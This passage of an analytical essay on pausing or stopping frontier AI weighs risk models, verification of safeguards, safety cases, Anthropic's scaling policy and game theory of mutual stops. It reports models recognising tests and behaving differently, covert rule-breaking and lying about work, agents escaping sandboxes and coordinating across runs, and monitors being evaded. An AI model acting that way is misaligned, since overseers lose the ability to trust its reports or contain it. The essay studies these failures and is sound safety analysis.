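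Counting only the survival of humanity can reverse the answer. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the other extinction risks that accumulate during a delay. Waiting is worthwhile as long as it improves the odds of a safe launch faster than those other risks reduce them. Suppose the launch risk starts at 2 percent and falls by a tenth each year, and everything else carries a 0.1 percent yearly risk of extinction. The best delay is then about seven years, whereas under Bostrom's formula it is zero. Binder was still surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could be rational to take.

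The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for faster growth. His answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which he represents with a parameter, γ. He compares 2 percent growth without AI to 10 percent with it:

| Value of γ | Highest acceptable risk, faster growth only | Highest acceptable risk if AI also halves the death rate |
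|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (value falls slowly) | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 (value falls quickly) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Higher incomes alone justify little risk at the values of γ that Jones considers more plausible. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of at most 7.1 percent. Longer lives justify much more, because a lower death rate directly offsets the risk of dying in a catastrophe. So the case against a long stop depends mostly on whether advanced AI would extend lives, and whether less dangerous AI could do the same.

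Giving more weight to future generations can support either a very low or a very high limit on the acceptable risk of extinction. Jones finds that if AI brings only growth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people discount the future less. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can exceed 90 percent, because all the later generations would live longer too. He also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, so anyone who thinks the chance of extinction is worse has reason to set a lower limit.

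Jones compares using the technology with not using it and notes that a delay may be best while the risk can still fall. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the analysis to pauses. An August 2025 correction reported a coding error in those results and found that pausing was the best choice in some cases.

The two-period model accounts for the harm of delay through *d*. At Bostrom's death rate, a *d* of 0.95 corresponds to a delay of about two years. Deaths during a pause are therefore a reason to keep it short and use the time well. They rule out a pause only if the loss from catastrophe is small compared with the benefit, or if nobody expects to learn or improve much during it.

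### When precaution forbids every option

Precautionary principles come in weak and strong forms. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers the weak forms sensible. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, for instance, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger forms call for caution until someone has established that an activity is safe. Sunstein (2003) sums up the attitude as "better safe than sorry". He objects that every option carries risks, so a principle that forbids any risky action forbids regulation too.

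Stopping AI development has many risks of its own. Bostrom warns that work might move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a pause, leading to a sudden and more dangerous jump in capabilities when it ends. Enforcing a global ban might require a powerful system of control that governments could abuse. A rule against taking any chance of irreversible harm would forbid both pausing and continuing development, since either could cause such harm.

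The option-value argument avoids this paralysis because it compares the choices by how much room each leaves to change course. A government can usually end a pause next month, but it cannot get published weights back. A pause loses some of this advantage if it is hard to end. Bostrom worries that a temporary moratorium could become permanent because, each time the launch date arrives, people prefer to wait a little longer. A stop justified as a way to keep options open therefore needs a workable exit condition.

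*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for special precautions against catastrophe. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay unjustifiably when precautions cost money now and the benefits come in the distant future. Some dangers also involve uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities, rather than measurable risk. The first two reasons don't support a stricter rule than the two-period model, because they are reasons to give *pL* its full weight, which the model already does.

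Only uncertainty could justify an absolute red line. One rule for choosing under uncertainty, known as maximin, is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of building is extinction and the worst result of stopping is a lost benefit, maximin rules out building, however good the safeguards are. But this argument depends on stopping carrying no risk of a comparable disaster. If stopping could also end in extinction, the worst outcomes are equally bad and maximin no longer favours stopping.

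### Deciding without reliable numbers

Nobody knows *p* or *L* well, and the thresholds are very sensitive to *p*. With *d* at 0.95 and *B* at 1, they are:

| Probability of catastrophe | A temporary stop wins above | A permanent stop wins above |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | *L* = 0.45 | *L* = 9 |
| 2% | *L* = 2.45 | *L* = 49 |
| 0.1% | *L* = 50 | *L* = 999 |

Jones found an even sharper break in another model, where AI brings 10 percent growth and a constant risk of extinction each year it is used. When the value of extra consumption falls slowly as people get richer and the yearly risk is 1 percent, the best choice is to use the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At 2 percent, the best choice is not to use it at all. Jones chose both risk figures for illustration, and experts could not tell which is closer to the truth.

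Rough estimates are sometimes enough to make a decision. If *p* is about 2 percent and *L* is between 5 and 40, a pause that will reveal whether the system is safe is worthwhile, but a permanent stop is not. Uncertainty about *p* can also be a reason to pause if the time will be used to find out more, though whether it will is harder to judge. A developer can make a pause look worthwhile by assuming that tests will improve, just as a company can make building look worthwhile by assuming a low *p*.

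In Bostrom's model of safety testing, a developer acts on evidence as it comes in. The developer initially considers seven risk levels, from 1 to 99 percent, equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The tests can separate terrible systems from passable ones but cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Even so, they improve the expected result. The best policy is to launch sooner after repeated passes and wait longer after failures, which usually leads to a short delay.

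A default stop can follow such a policy, but a moratorium with a fixed end date or an absolute red line cannot. Some people would still consider any delay short enough to satisfy Bostrom's model too risky. The mathematician Olle Häggström was 58 when he wrote *Full speed ahead*, an age at which a faster launch should look relatively attractive on Bostrom's assumptions. He calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances and fears that AI could kill him before he reaches 65.

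## Safeguards that cannot be verified as a reason to stop

A risk of irreversible harm can justify a permanent stop if it stays too high whatever engineers do, or if nobody can tell whether they have reduced it enough. A safeguard threshold works only if someone can judge whether the safeguards are adequate. If no obtainable evidence could settle that, a developer required to stop unless the system is safe must stop, just as under an unconditional ban.

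Nobody can directly observe R(*c*, *S*), the risk that remains with safeguards *S*. Reviewers can only form an upper estimate, U, from the evidence they have. A rule that puts the burden of proof on the developer therefore allows work to proceed only if that estimate is within the tolerated risk T:

U ≤ T.

Better safeguards lower R, but they help the developer only if some evidence can bring U down too. If U would stay above T whatever evidence anyone collected, the developer must stop, even if the system is safe.

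This argument depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a rule stops work only once someone has shown that the risk is too high, work can continue when nobody knows the risk. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes Sean Heelan's view that developers should run reinforcement learning (RL) only if they can guarantee that it will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. If that guarantee is hard to give, Heelan considers this the lab's problem. Thezvi would accept some interference if OpenAI could afford the damage and paid for it, but thinks unbounded damage could be a very different situation.

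### How many clean trials it takes

Suppose testers run *n* independent trials of a safeguard and see no failures. If each trial fails with probability *p*, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in 20. A bound of one in a million needs about three million clean trials, and a single failure raises the number to about 4.7 million. If all 141,000 evaluation runs that Anthropic reviewed in 2026 had been clean, the bound would have been about one in 47,000.

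A low failure rate can still mean many failures if people use the system a lot. If each use has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of at least one failure over *N* uses is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. A system that fails once in a million uses has a 63 percent chance of failing at least once over a million uses. To show that the chance of any failure over *N* uses is below 1 percent, testers need about 300*N* trials without a failure, so they would have to test the system about 300 times as much as people will use it.

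A clean record in real use is also weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who at first considers every failure rate equally likely, and then sees *n* uses without a failure, should put the chance that the next *n* will also be clean at only about 50%.

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear software faced this problem long before AI developers did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a program that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would take more than a million years to see the first failure when running one copy, and 114 years when running 10,000 copies at once.

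They also asked whether testers could extrapolate from the rate at which programmers fix bugs. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to less than 0.1 percent after the sixth. If that trend held, programmers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. AI developers similarly test, fix and retest their models. Each round of training also changes the model, so failure-free trials of the old version may not apply to the new one.

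*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) observes that developers of the most critical software do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it is dependable enough. Dependability requirements are often near or beyond what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can show they have achieved. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood) describes the reliability levels that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest".

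Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that act rarely but run quickly in tests. If a program handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time for the same target falls to 16 days. AI developers can sometimes test this way too, since they can run many copies of a model at once and a short question takes only seconds. Three million short trials may well be feasible. But an agent's task can take hours or days, and someone must then judge whether the agent did anything wrong.

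### Why clean AI tests count for less

The 3/*n* bound assumes the trials are independent, but AI testers often write a few thousand scenarios and generate many variants of each. If three million trials consist of 3,000 scenarios with 1,000 variants each, and all the variants of a scenario come out the same way, the testers effectively have 3,000 trials, and the bound is one in 1,000 rather than one in a million. Separate runs can also influence each other, as they did when OpenAI's agents used an improvised message board during an evaluation in June 2026.

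The bound also assumes that testers notice every failure. They may miss one in a long session in which each step looks acceptable. OpenAI had this problem with its long-running model.

A further difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test. In Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, David Robinson, who used to lead the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, warns that the latest models may score well on alignment tests they recognise but behave differently in use.

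*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reports on training two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or lying about their work. In one of them, o3, the rate of covert actions in the tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models' reasoning also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions, so the improvement may be smaller in real use than in the tests.

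A simple extension of the bound shows how much these problems matter. Let *q* be the share of tests that the model recognises, and suppose that it always behaves well in those. Let *s* be the share of failures that testers notice. Each trial then reveals a failure with probability *p*(1 − *q*)*s*, so after *n* clean trials the bound on *p* becomes

3 / [*n*(1 − *q*)*s*].

| Independent trials | Tests the model recognises | Failures testers notice | Bound on failure rate in use |
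|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | None | All | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 3 million | 90% | All | 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 million | 99% | Half | 1 in 5,000 |
| 3,000 | None | All | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 90% | Half | 1 in 50 |
| Any number | All | Any share | No bound |

More testing can make up for a high *q* if testers know what *q* is, but they usually do not. They can count how often a model's reasoning mentions being tested, but the model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

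This makes monitorability important, which OpenAI defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes out its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves it out. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. InfoCom reports that OpenAI has found monitoring harder as capability grows, and therefore wants monitorability to be the first criterion in shared limits. If that pattern continues, *s* falls as models become more dangerous, and estimates of *q* become less reliable.

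The formula does not account for attackers. A filter might fail on only one in a million ordinary requests, but an attacker searches for the request that gets through, then repeats or shares it. For people who have that request, the failure rate may be close to 100 percent. Attackers also keep changing their methods after testing ends. If a red team tries for weeks and fails, that is good evidence that attackers with similar skill, time and tools would fail too, but weaker evidence about attackers with more.

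### Whether layers solve the problem

Developers could run far fewer trials if they could test each layer of protection separately. If two layers fail independently, each once in 1,000 attempts, both fail together once in a million. They would need about 3,000 trials without a failure for each layer, instead of three million for the whole system.

Butler and Finelli examined the same idea in software, where separate teams write different versions of a program so that if one fails, another can still work. They concluded that experiments could not establish that the versions fail independently at very low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence were too weak to justify assuming it. AI safeguards may well fail together too. If a developer uses one model to monitor another from the same family, both may overlook the same unusual action. A capable model that escapes its sandbox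 may also be able to interfere with its monitors.

OpenAI also relies on different safeguards as a model gets closer to release. During training, the company relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". Alignment and controls on the wider system become more important once people use the model for practical work. An engineer can check whether a network connects to the internet, but has no comparable way to check what a model will do with that connection. OpenAI therefore depends more on alignment, the safeguard that is hardest to verify, as it gives the model more access.

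### Safety cases for training

If no single test can settle the question, a developer could build a safety case, an argument from several kinds of evidence, and remain stopped by default until reviewers accept it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties such a case to deployment "in a given context", and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, including training and fine-tuning.

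A developer's task is easier if it only has to show that a model is safe in one context, rather than everywhere. For a training run, the developer might argue that the model has no internet access, that staff could stop it quickly and that its weights are secure. Reviewers can check much of this by inspecting the computers, but inspection has limits, as OpenAI learned when its agents found faulty settings that let them out of their sandboxes.

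OpenAI put its largest RL run on hold in August 2026 without anyone having to show that the run was dangerous. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

The guidelines OpenAI published on 28 September set out what the safety documentation for a frontier RL run should cover. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of the technical guidelines. The last column of the table below shows what a reviewer would still struggle to establish.

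| Part of the safety case | What the developer should do | What remains hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and rewards | Review the data with people and AI agents, and penalise models that exploit the training environment | Whether every exploitable task has come to light |
| Alignment tests | Track whether models recognise tests, and block the run past set limits | Whether a model recognises a test without showing it |
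| Model reasoning | Keep automated graders from seeing it, so that training does not teach the model to evade monitoring | Whether the reasoning reveals what the model will do |
| Containment | Use partly trained models to attack the sandboxes and every service the model could reach | Whether a stronger model would find another route |
| Monitoring | Watch live for misaligned actions, with a system that catches as many as possible | How many actions the monitor misses |

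In ordinary red-teaming, the attackers may be less capable than the model the sandbox must hold. The containment guideline addresses this weakness if the attackers are saved versions of the model in training, since their ability is close to that model's. They may still be less capable than the finished model, however, and they might deliberately withhold a weakness they find.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines also say that several senior people should review a run's safety case, and each should be able to veto the run. These reviewers include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders responsible for the run should answer for the safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

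Other guidelines make it easier to investigate and repair any failures that still happen. Developers should keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. They should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model's output, for example to generate training data or grade other models, so that they can undo the effects. These measures are not evidence that the run was safe to start.

The guidelines cover only RL, not internal or external deployment. A developer could therefore satisfy them and still have no safety case for using the trained model.

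thezvi thinks that full implementation would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice, but would still not amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. The post also objects that the guidelines do not count an attempted misaligned act as an incident from the moment the model tries it, even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. This matters for verification because a blocked attempt shows that the model's alignment failed, even though another layer held. A developer that counted only the harm that got through would overestimate its alignment training.

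A safety case also depends on knowing what could go wrong. Nuclear engineers in the 1970s estimated the risk of an accident by breaking it down into component failures and giving each a probability. Jackson and colleagues point out that this method relies on people being able to broadly identify and specify failures in advance, which makes it a poor fit for general-purpose AI. Language models can also fail in ways that hide the error. In one adaptation of the nuclear method, assessors work systematically through a model's capabilities, knowledge and available tools, then give a range for each risk and record their assumptions. Reviewers can challenge those assumptions, but a range may still be too wide to show that the risk is below T.

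OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings emergent complexity. If it had required the rigour of aviation or nuclear power before training, its default stop would have halted frontier RL indefinitely. Instead, it resumed RL three days after publishing the guidelines, on evidence that was useful but fell short of that standard. The strictness of a default stop therefore depends almost entirely on how much evidence the reviewers demand. Developers may also have reasons to run weak tests if they expect a poor result to stop their work.

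### Industries that went ahead without proof

Society normally adopts technology without waiting for proof of extreme reliability. Passenger aircraft use digital flight controls, although Littlewood and Strigini found that the most critical software has usually not been rigorously shown to be reliable enough. Regulators rely instead on careful design, inspection, feasible amounts of testing and experience in service. On this view, AI developers should not have to meet a statistical standard that aircraft makers have never met.

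The comparison with aircraft works for AI harms that are limited and detectable. If a model sometimes deletes a customer's files, its developer can pay for the damage, withdraw the model and learn from the failure. The comparison works less well when the first serious failure could be a catastrophe, because nobody could then collect the service record that makes aircraft trustworthy. An AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which aircraft software does not do.

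Robinson wants AI developers to operate with the redundancy and slow planning of nuclear power plants or busy airports, so that one human mistake cannot lead to disaster. But he argues that a major loss of control over AI would do far more harm than a single meltdown. If so, following nuclear practice would improve safety, but it would not show that the remaining risk was acceptable. Unverified safeguards are therefore a good reason for caution in general, but a reason to stop only where a failure could be too large or too hard to reverse for anyone to learn from it safely.

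### Whether the limit is permanent

The 3/*n* bound is a mathematical limit on what anyone can conclude from clean results alone, so better technology will not change it. Experience with ordinary software suggests that the practical problem can also last a long time. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level. Yet the standard's 2010 edition, published 17 years after the two classic papers, described demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way as very difficult.

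Testers can do more than count clean results. If researchers could reliably read a model's intentions from its internal activity, they would have evidence that does not depend on how it behaves in a test. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models and methods. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, and Transluce will examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look in OpenAI's largest RL run for misbehaviour that existing tests and monitors missed.

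Apollo Research will assess whether training encouraged models to work against their developer, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, and whether models have attempted it during internal use. It will also assess whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it, which bears directly on *s*, the share of failures that testers notice. If Apollo found many hidden failures, OpenAI would have to treat its earlier clean results as much weaker evidence.

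The assessments are short, and access is limited. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Transluce cannot publish results from that assessment about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Even if the assessors find strong evidence, outsiders may see only part of it.

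Existing tests also have some value. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or had not done, and more willing to go beyond its instructions without asking. Because these tests could produce an unwelcome result, a pass would also be some evidence of safety.

Better tools could therefore make AI safeguards verifiable, but only if they improve faster than models become harder to monitor. The evidence so far does not show whether they will. It indicates only that nobody can currently verify some safeguards to the standard needed when failure could be catastrophic.

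### What this means for the wording of a line

An absolute red line implies that no safeguard could make an activity acceptable. This is too strong if the reason for the line is that nobody can currently verify the safeguards. A default stop fits that reason better because it stops the same work today but lets it resume if verification improves.

The wording of the exit condition still matters. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI's position that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". This wording doesn't specify who must establish safety or how, so a developer and its critics could disagree about whether the condition had been met and have no way to settle the matter. "Unless and until an independent reviewer has confirmed that it can be done safely" would clearly require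 the developer to wait when the evidence is missing.

Drafters could also require reviewers to test the verification method before relying on it. For example, reviewers could plant 100 faults in a set of models and count how many the testers find without being told where they are. If the testers found 60, a clean result should count for much less than if they had found 99. Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, so the estimate of *s* could be optimistic, but it would still be better than assuming that testers find every fault.

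Unverifiability also weakens red lines that depend on capability tests, because a model that can hide the tested capability may never trigger them. To cover that case, a rule must either use a trigger that does not depend on the model's test performance, such as the amount of computation used in training, or require the developer to halt until it has shown that the model is below the line.

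## Whether a promise to stop can be believed

A well-drafted red line does little good if the developer can remove it when it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic published its promise to pause in September 2023 and dropped it in February 2026.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem of time inconsistency, in which the best plan to announce today may not be the best plan to follow later, even if nothing unexpected happens in between. In one of their examples, a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain announces that it will never pay for flood defences. If people believe this, they build elsewhere and no defences are needed. But once houses are standing there, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so the government pays. People who foresee this ignore the announcement and build.

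A promise to stop training can fail because the developer's incentives change after making it. When the developer makes the promise, the dangerous model is years away, so it gains the trust of regulators and recruits while giving up almost nothing. By the time the model is nearly ready, the developer has already had those benefits, has spent a great deal of money, and has competitors close behind.

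In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling, another economist, studied how to make promises believable. His general answer was to give up the ability to break them without penalty. He pointed out that a company benefits from the "right" to be sued because others will then rely on its promises.

Time inconsistency is the part of a developer's reversal that anyone could have predicted on the day of the promise. It does not include changes the developer makes because it has learned something new.

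### Anthropic's policy, version by version

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) originally set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with stricter safeguards than the last. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

The commitment had an escape clause from the start, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, describes how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. From October 2024 Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate.

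Anthropic could also avoid a requirement more easily by amending the policy. An amendment can remove any requirement for any reason, while an escape clause applies only under the conditions it states. Even so, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by describing itself as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

| Version | Effective date | Changes that affect when Anthropic would stop, or who checks |
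|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Wider escape clause; ability to replicate autonomously prompts more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research; no more promise to define tests for the next level in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
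| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No general pause commitment; delays depend on competitors |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | States that Anthropic remains free to pause in other cases |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, can request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revised threshold for automated AI research |

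Version 3.4 appears to be the latest at the start of December 2026.

Anthropic made some of the early changes to its policy after it had trouble complying. In October 2024, the company admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal and extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work.

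Anthropic narrowed the rule on insiders in the same month it first activated ASL-3 safeguards. It explained that people seeking weapons were more likely to get past a model's filters than to steal the model. This reason is plausible, but a company that found the requirement too expensive could have made the same change.

### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment

In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said that capability thresholds had turned out to be far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

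Governments had also begun to give priority to competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for higher levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

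Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds a collective-action argument that one developer pausing alone could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused. If the others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research.

The ambiguous tests and the political climate were at least partly new information, but Anthropic had expected acting alone to be difficult. It says it recognised when it wrote the first policy that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. This part of the reversal fits time inconsistency well, because Anthropic had made a promise it might be able to keep only with help it did not control.

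### When Anthropic now promises to delay

Version 3.4 ties the remaining commitments to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The definition also covers a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due largely to automated research, if the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

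| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, now or soon, can make strong safety arguments | Delay as needed until its own protection is at least as good |
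| Competitors are close and their safety is weak or unknown | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

The first promise can end without any improvement in safety, because it ends once a competitor catches up. It may also rarely apply, because Amodei says the leading US developers are close together. The second promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive or careless company can prevent it from applying. Anthropic promises nothing for the situation that is most likely in a close race.

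It is also hard to tell whether Anthropic has reached the threshold. WPXI reports that Anthropic's pace on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, and that METR credited much of the increase to AI itself. This resembles the policy's definition but does not show that Anthropic has met it, because the policy compares progress in overall capabilities with the fastest extended progress seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three model generations. Since July, the policy has also excluded cases where AI speeds up research but overall progress stays constant or slows.

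Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, can propose changes, which the board approves in consultation with the trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. A developer could make its promise more believable by requiring itself to give a year's notice before weakening it, which would stop the developer from changing the rule while a valuable model was waiting.

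### The people who had relied on it

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0, then came to see it more favourably. They set out three options Anthropic had when it no longer expected to keep its promise. It could have paused anyway and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise on paper and used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to play down how much risk its own models added. Or it could have dropped the promise openly and explained why, which they considered the best of the three.

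They still thought something was lost when Anthropic weakened its public commitment to pause. Breaking the original commitment would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators, and keeping it would have sent a strong warning about the danger. A report that admits a high risk while justifying a release is unlikely to have the same effect. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitment without adopting any of Anthropic's new transparency measures. They argued that Anthropic could have made more commitments that did not depend on competitors, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals.

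Some of the angrier critics said Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them that the policy would hold the company to its commitments even when it was tempted to break them, and that people had chosen careers because of it. They asked why Anthropic had not said plainly that the pause depended on competitors, if it always had. One pointed out that a company has not committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

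Holden Karnofsky, who popularised if-then commitments before leading the work on version 3.0, accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he said he would never have agreed that a completely new kind of policy should change only in its details. He had seen few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made plans based on those promises. His writing had presented if-then commitments mainly as a route to regulation, and his 2024 primer had recommended escape clauses.

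That defence is stronger for Karnofsky than for Anthropic. People who read his primer had fair warning, but Anthropic's summary called the policy a public commitment and put the exception in a footnote. Writers at GovAI also conclude that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pause was binding. The critics have a good case that the company benefited from a promise that sounded firmer than it was, but a weaker case that it acted unreasonably in February 2026, because that depends on whether a one-sided pause would have made anyone safer.

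### A game with two developers

Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to stop or continue. The table gives the value of each outcome to A, then to B.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A continues | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B would both rather stop together than race. But if B stops, A gets 4 by continuing and only 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by stopping. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so they race. A one-sided stop is unstable because if A stops alone, it can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by starting again.

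A mutual stop can last if they face the same choice every month. Suppose each stops for as long as the other does, and continues forever after the other breaks the stop. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to next month's result compared with this month's. Keeping to the stop is worth 3/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings 4 this month and 2 in every later month. The stop holds if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ),

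which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

This assumes that each developer sees what the other did before choosing again. If a breach comes to light with probability *q* each month, the condition becomes

δ ≥ 1/(1 + *q*).

| Chance of discovering a breach each month | Weight on the future needed for a mutual stop |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.91 |
| 0% | No weight below 1 is enough |

An ordinary company gives next month nearly as much weight as this one, so even fairly poor monitoring might be enough to deter cheating. Monitoring has to be better when a developer thinks the race is about to end. If it sees a one-in-three chance each month that someone will win for good, the weight it gives next month (δ) falls to about 0.67, and the chance of discovering cheating has to be at least 50 percent. A mutual stop is therefore most fragile when the models are most powerful. A commenter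 on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) similarly expected Amodei not to fake a pause unless superintelligence was only months away, because until then he would lose trust for very little gain.

The payoffs in the game are assumptions, and shared danger could change them. If continuing alone might also kill the people who continue, their payoff for doing so could fall from 4 to 2.5. Each developer would then prefer to stop if it trusted the other to stop. Convincing evidence of danger could therefore do more than another promise to bring about a mutual stop.

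But developers may disagree about whose AI is dangerous. Another commenter defended Anthropic with a rough example. If a company thinks things have an 80 percent chance of going well when it builds the technology and 60 percent when someone else does, then by its own estimate, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. However, every developer can believe the same about itself. All of them would then continue, and at least some would be wrong about being the safer choice.

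Anthropic's promises about competitors resemble the strategy of stopping only while others do. They could help bring about a mutual stop, but only if the companies can see enough of each other's work to know when to respond.

### Whether outsiders can check a pause

When Amodei announced the six-week pretraining delay, one reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether it was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. An outsider couldn't tell whether the company was giving something up or was simply between pretraining runs.

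To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know when Anthropic had planned to start the run before it considered a delay, whether it had begun similar work under another name, and what it was using its chips for instead. The original November start date is weak evidence if nobody outside the company saw it beforehand. Measuring a data centre's electricity use would not help much either, because chips use power whether they are pretraining a model, running RL or serving customers.

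Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report breaches anonymously, the company promises not to retaliate, and its agreements cannot prevent anyone from raising safety concerns. These protections make exposure more likely than it would be at a company without them. An employee could easily recognise a large run that began in December, but it would be much harder to prove that nobody had ever seriously intended to start in November.

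An outright lie has also been riskier for Anthropic since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026, because investors could sue over false statements. But a company could still present a routine delay as a sacrifice.

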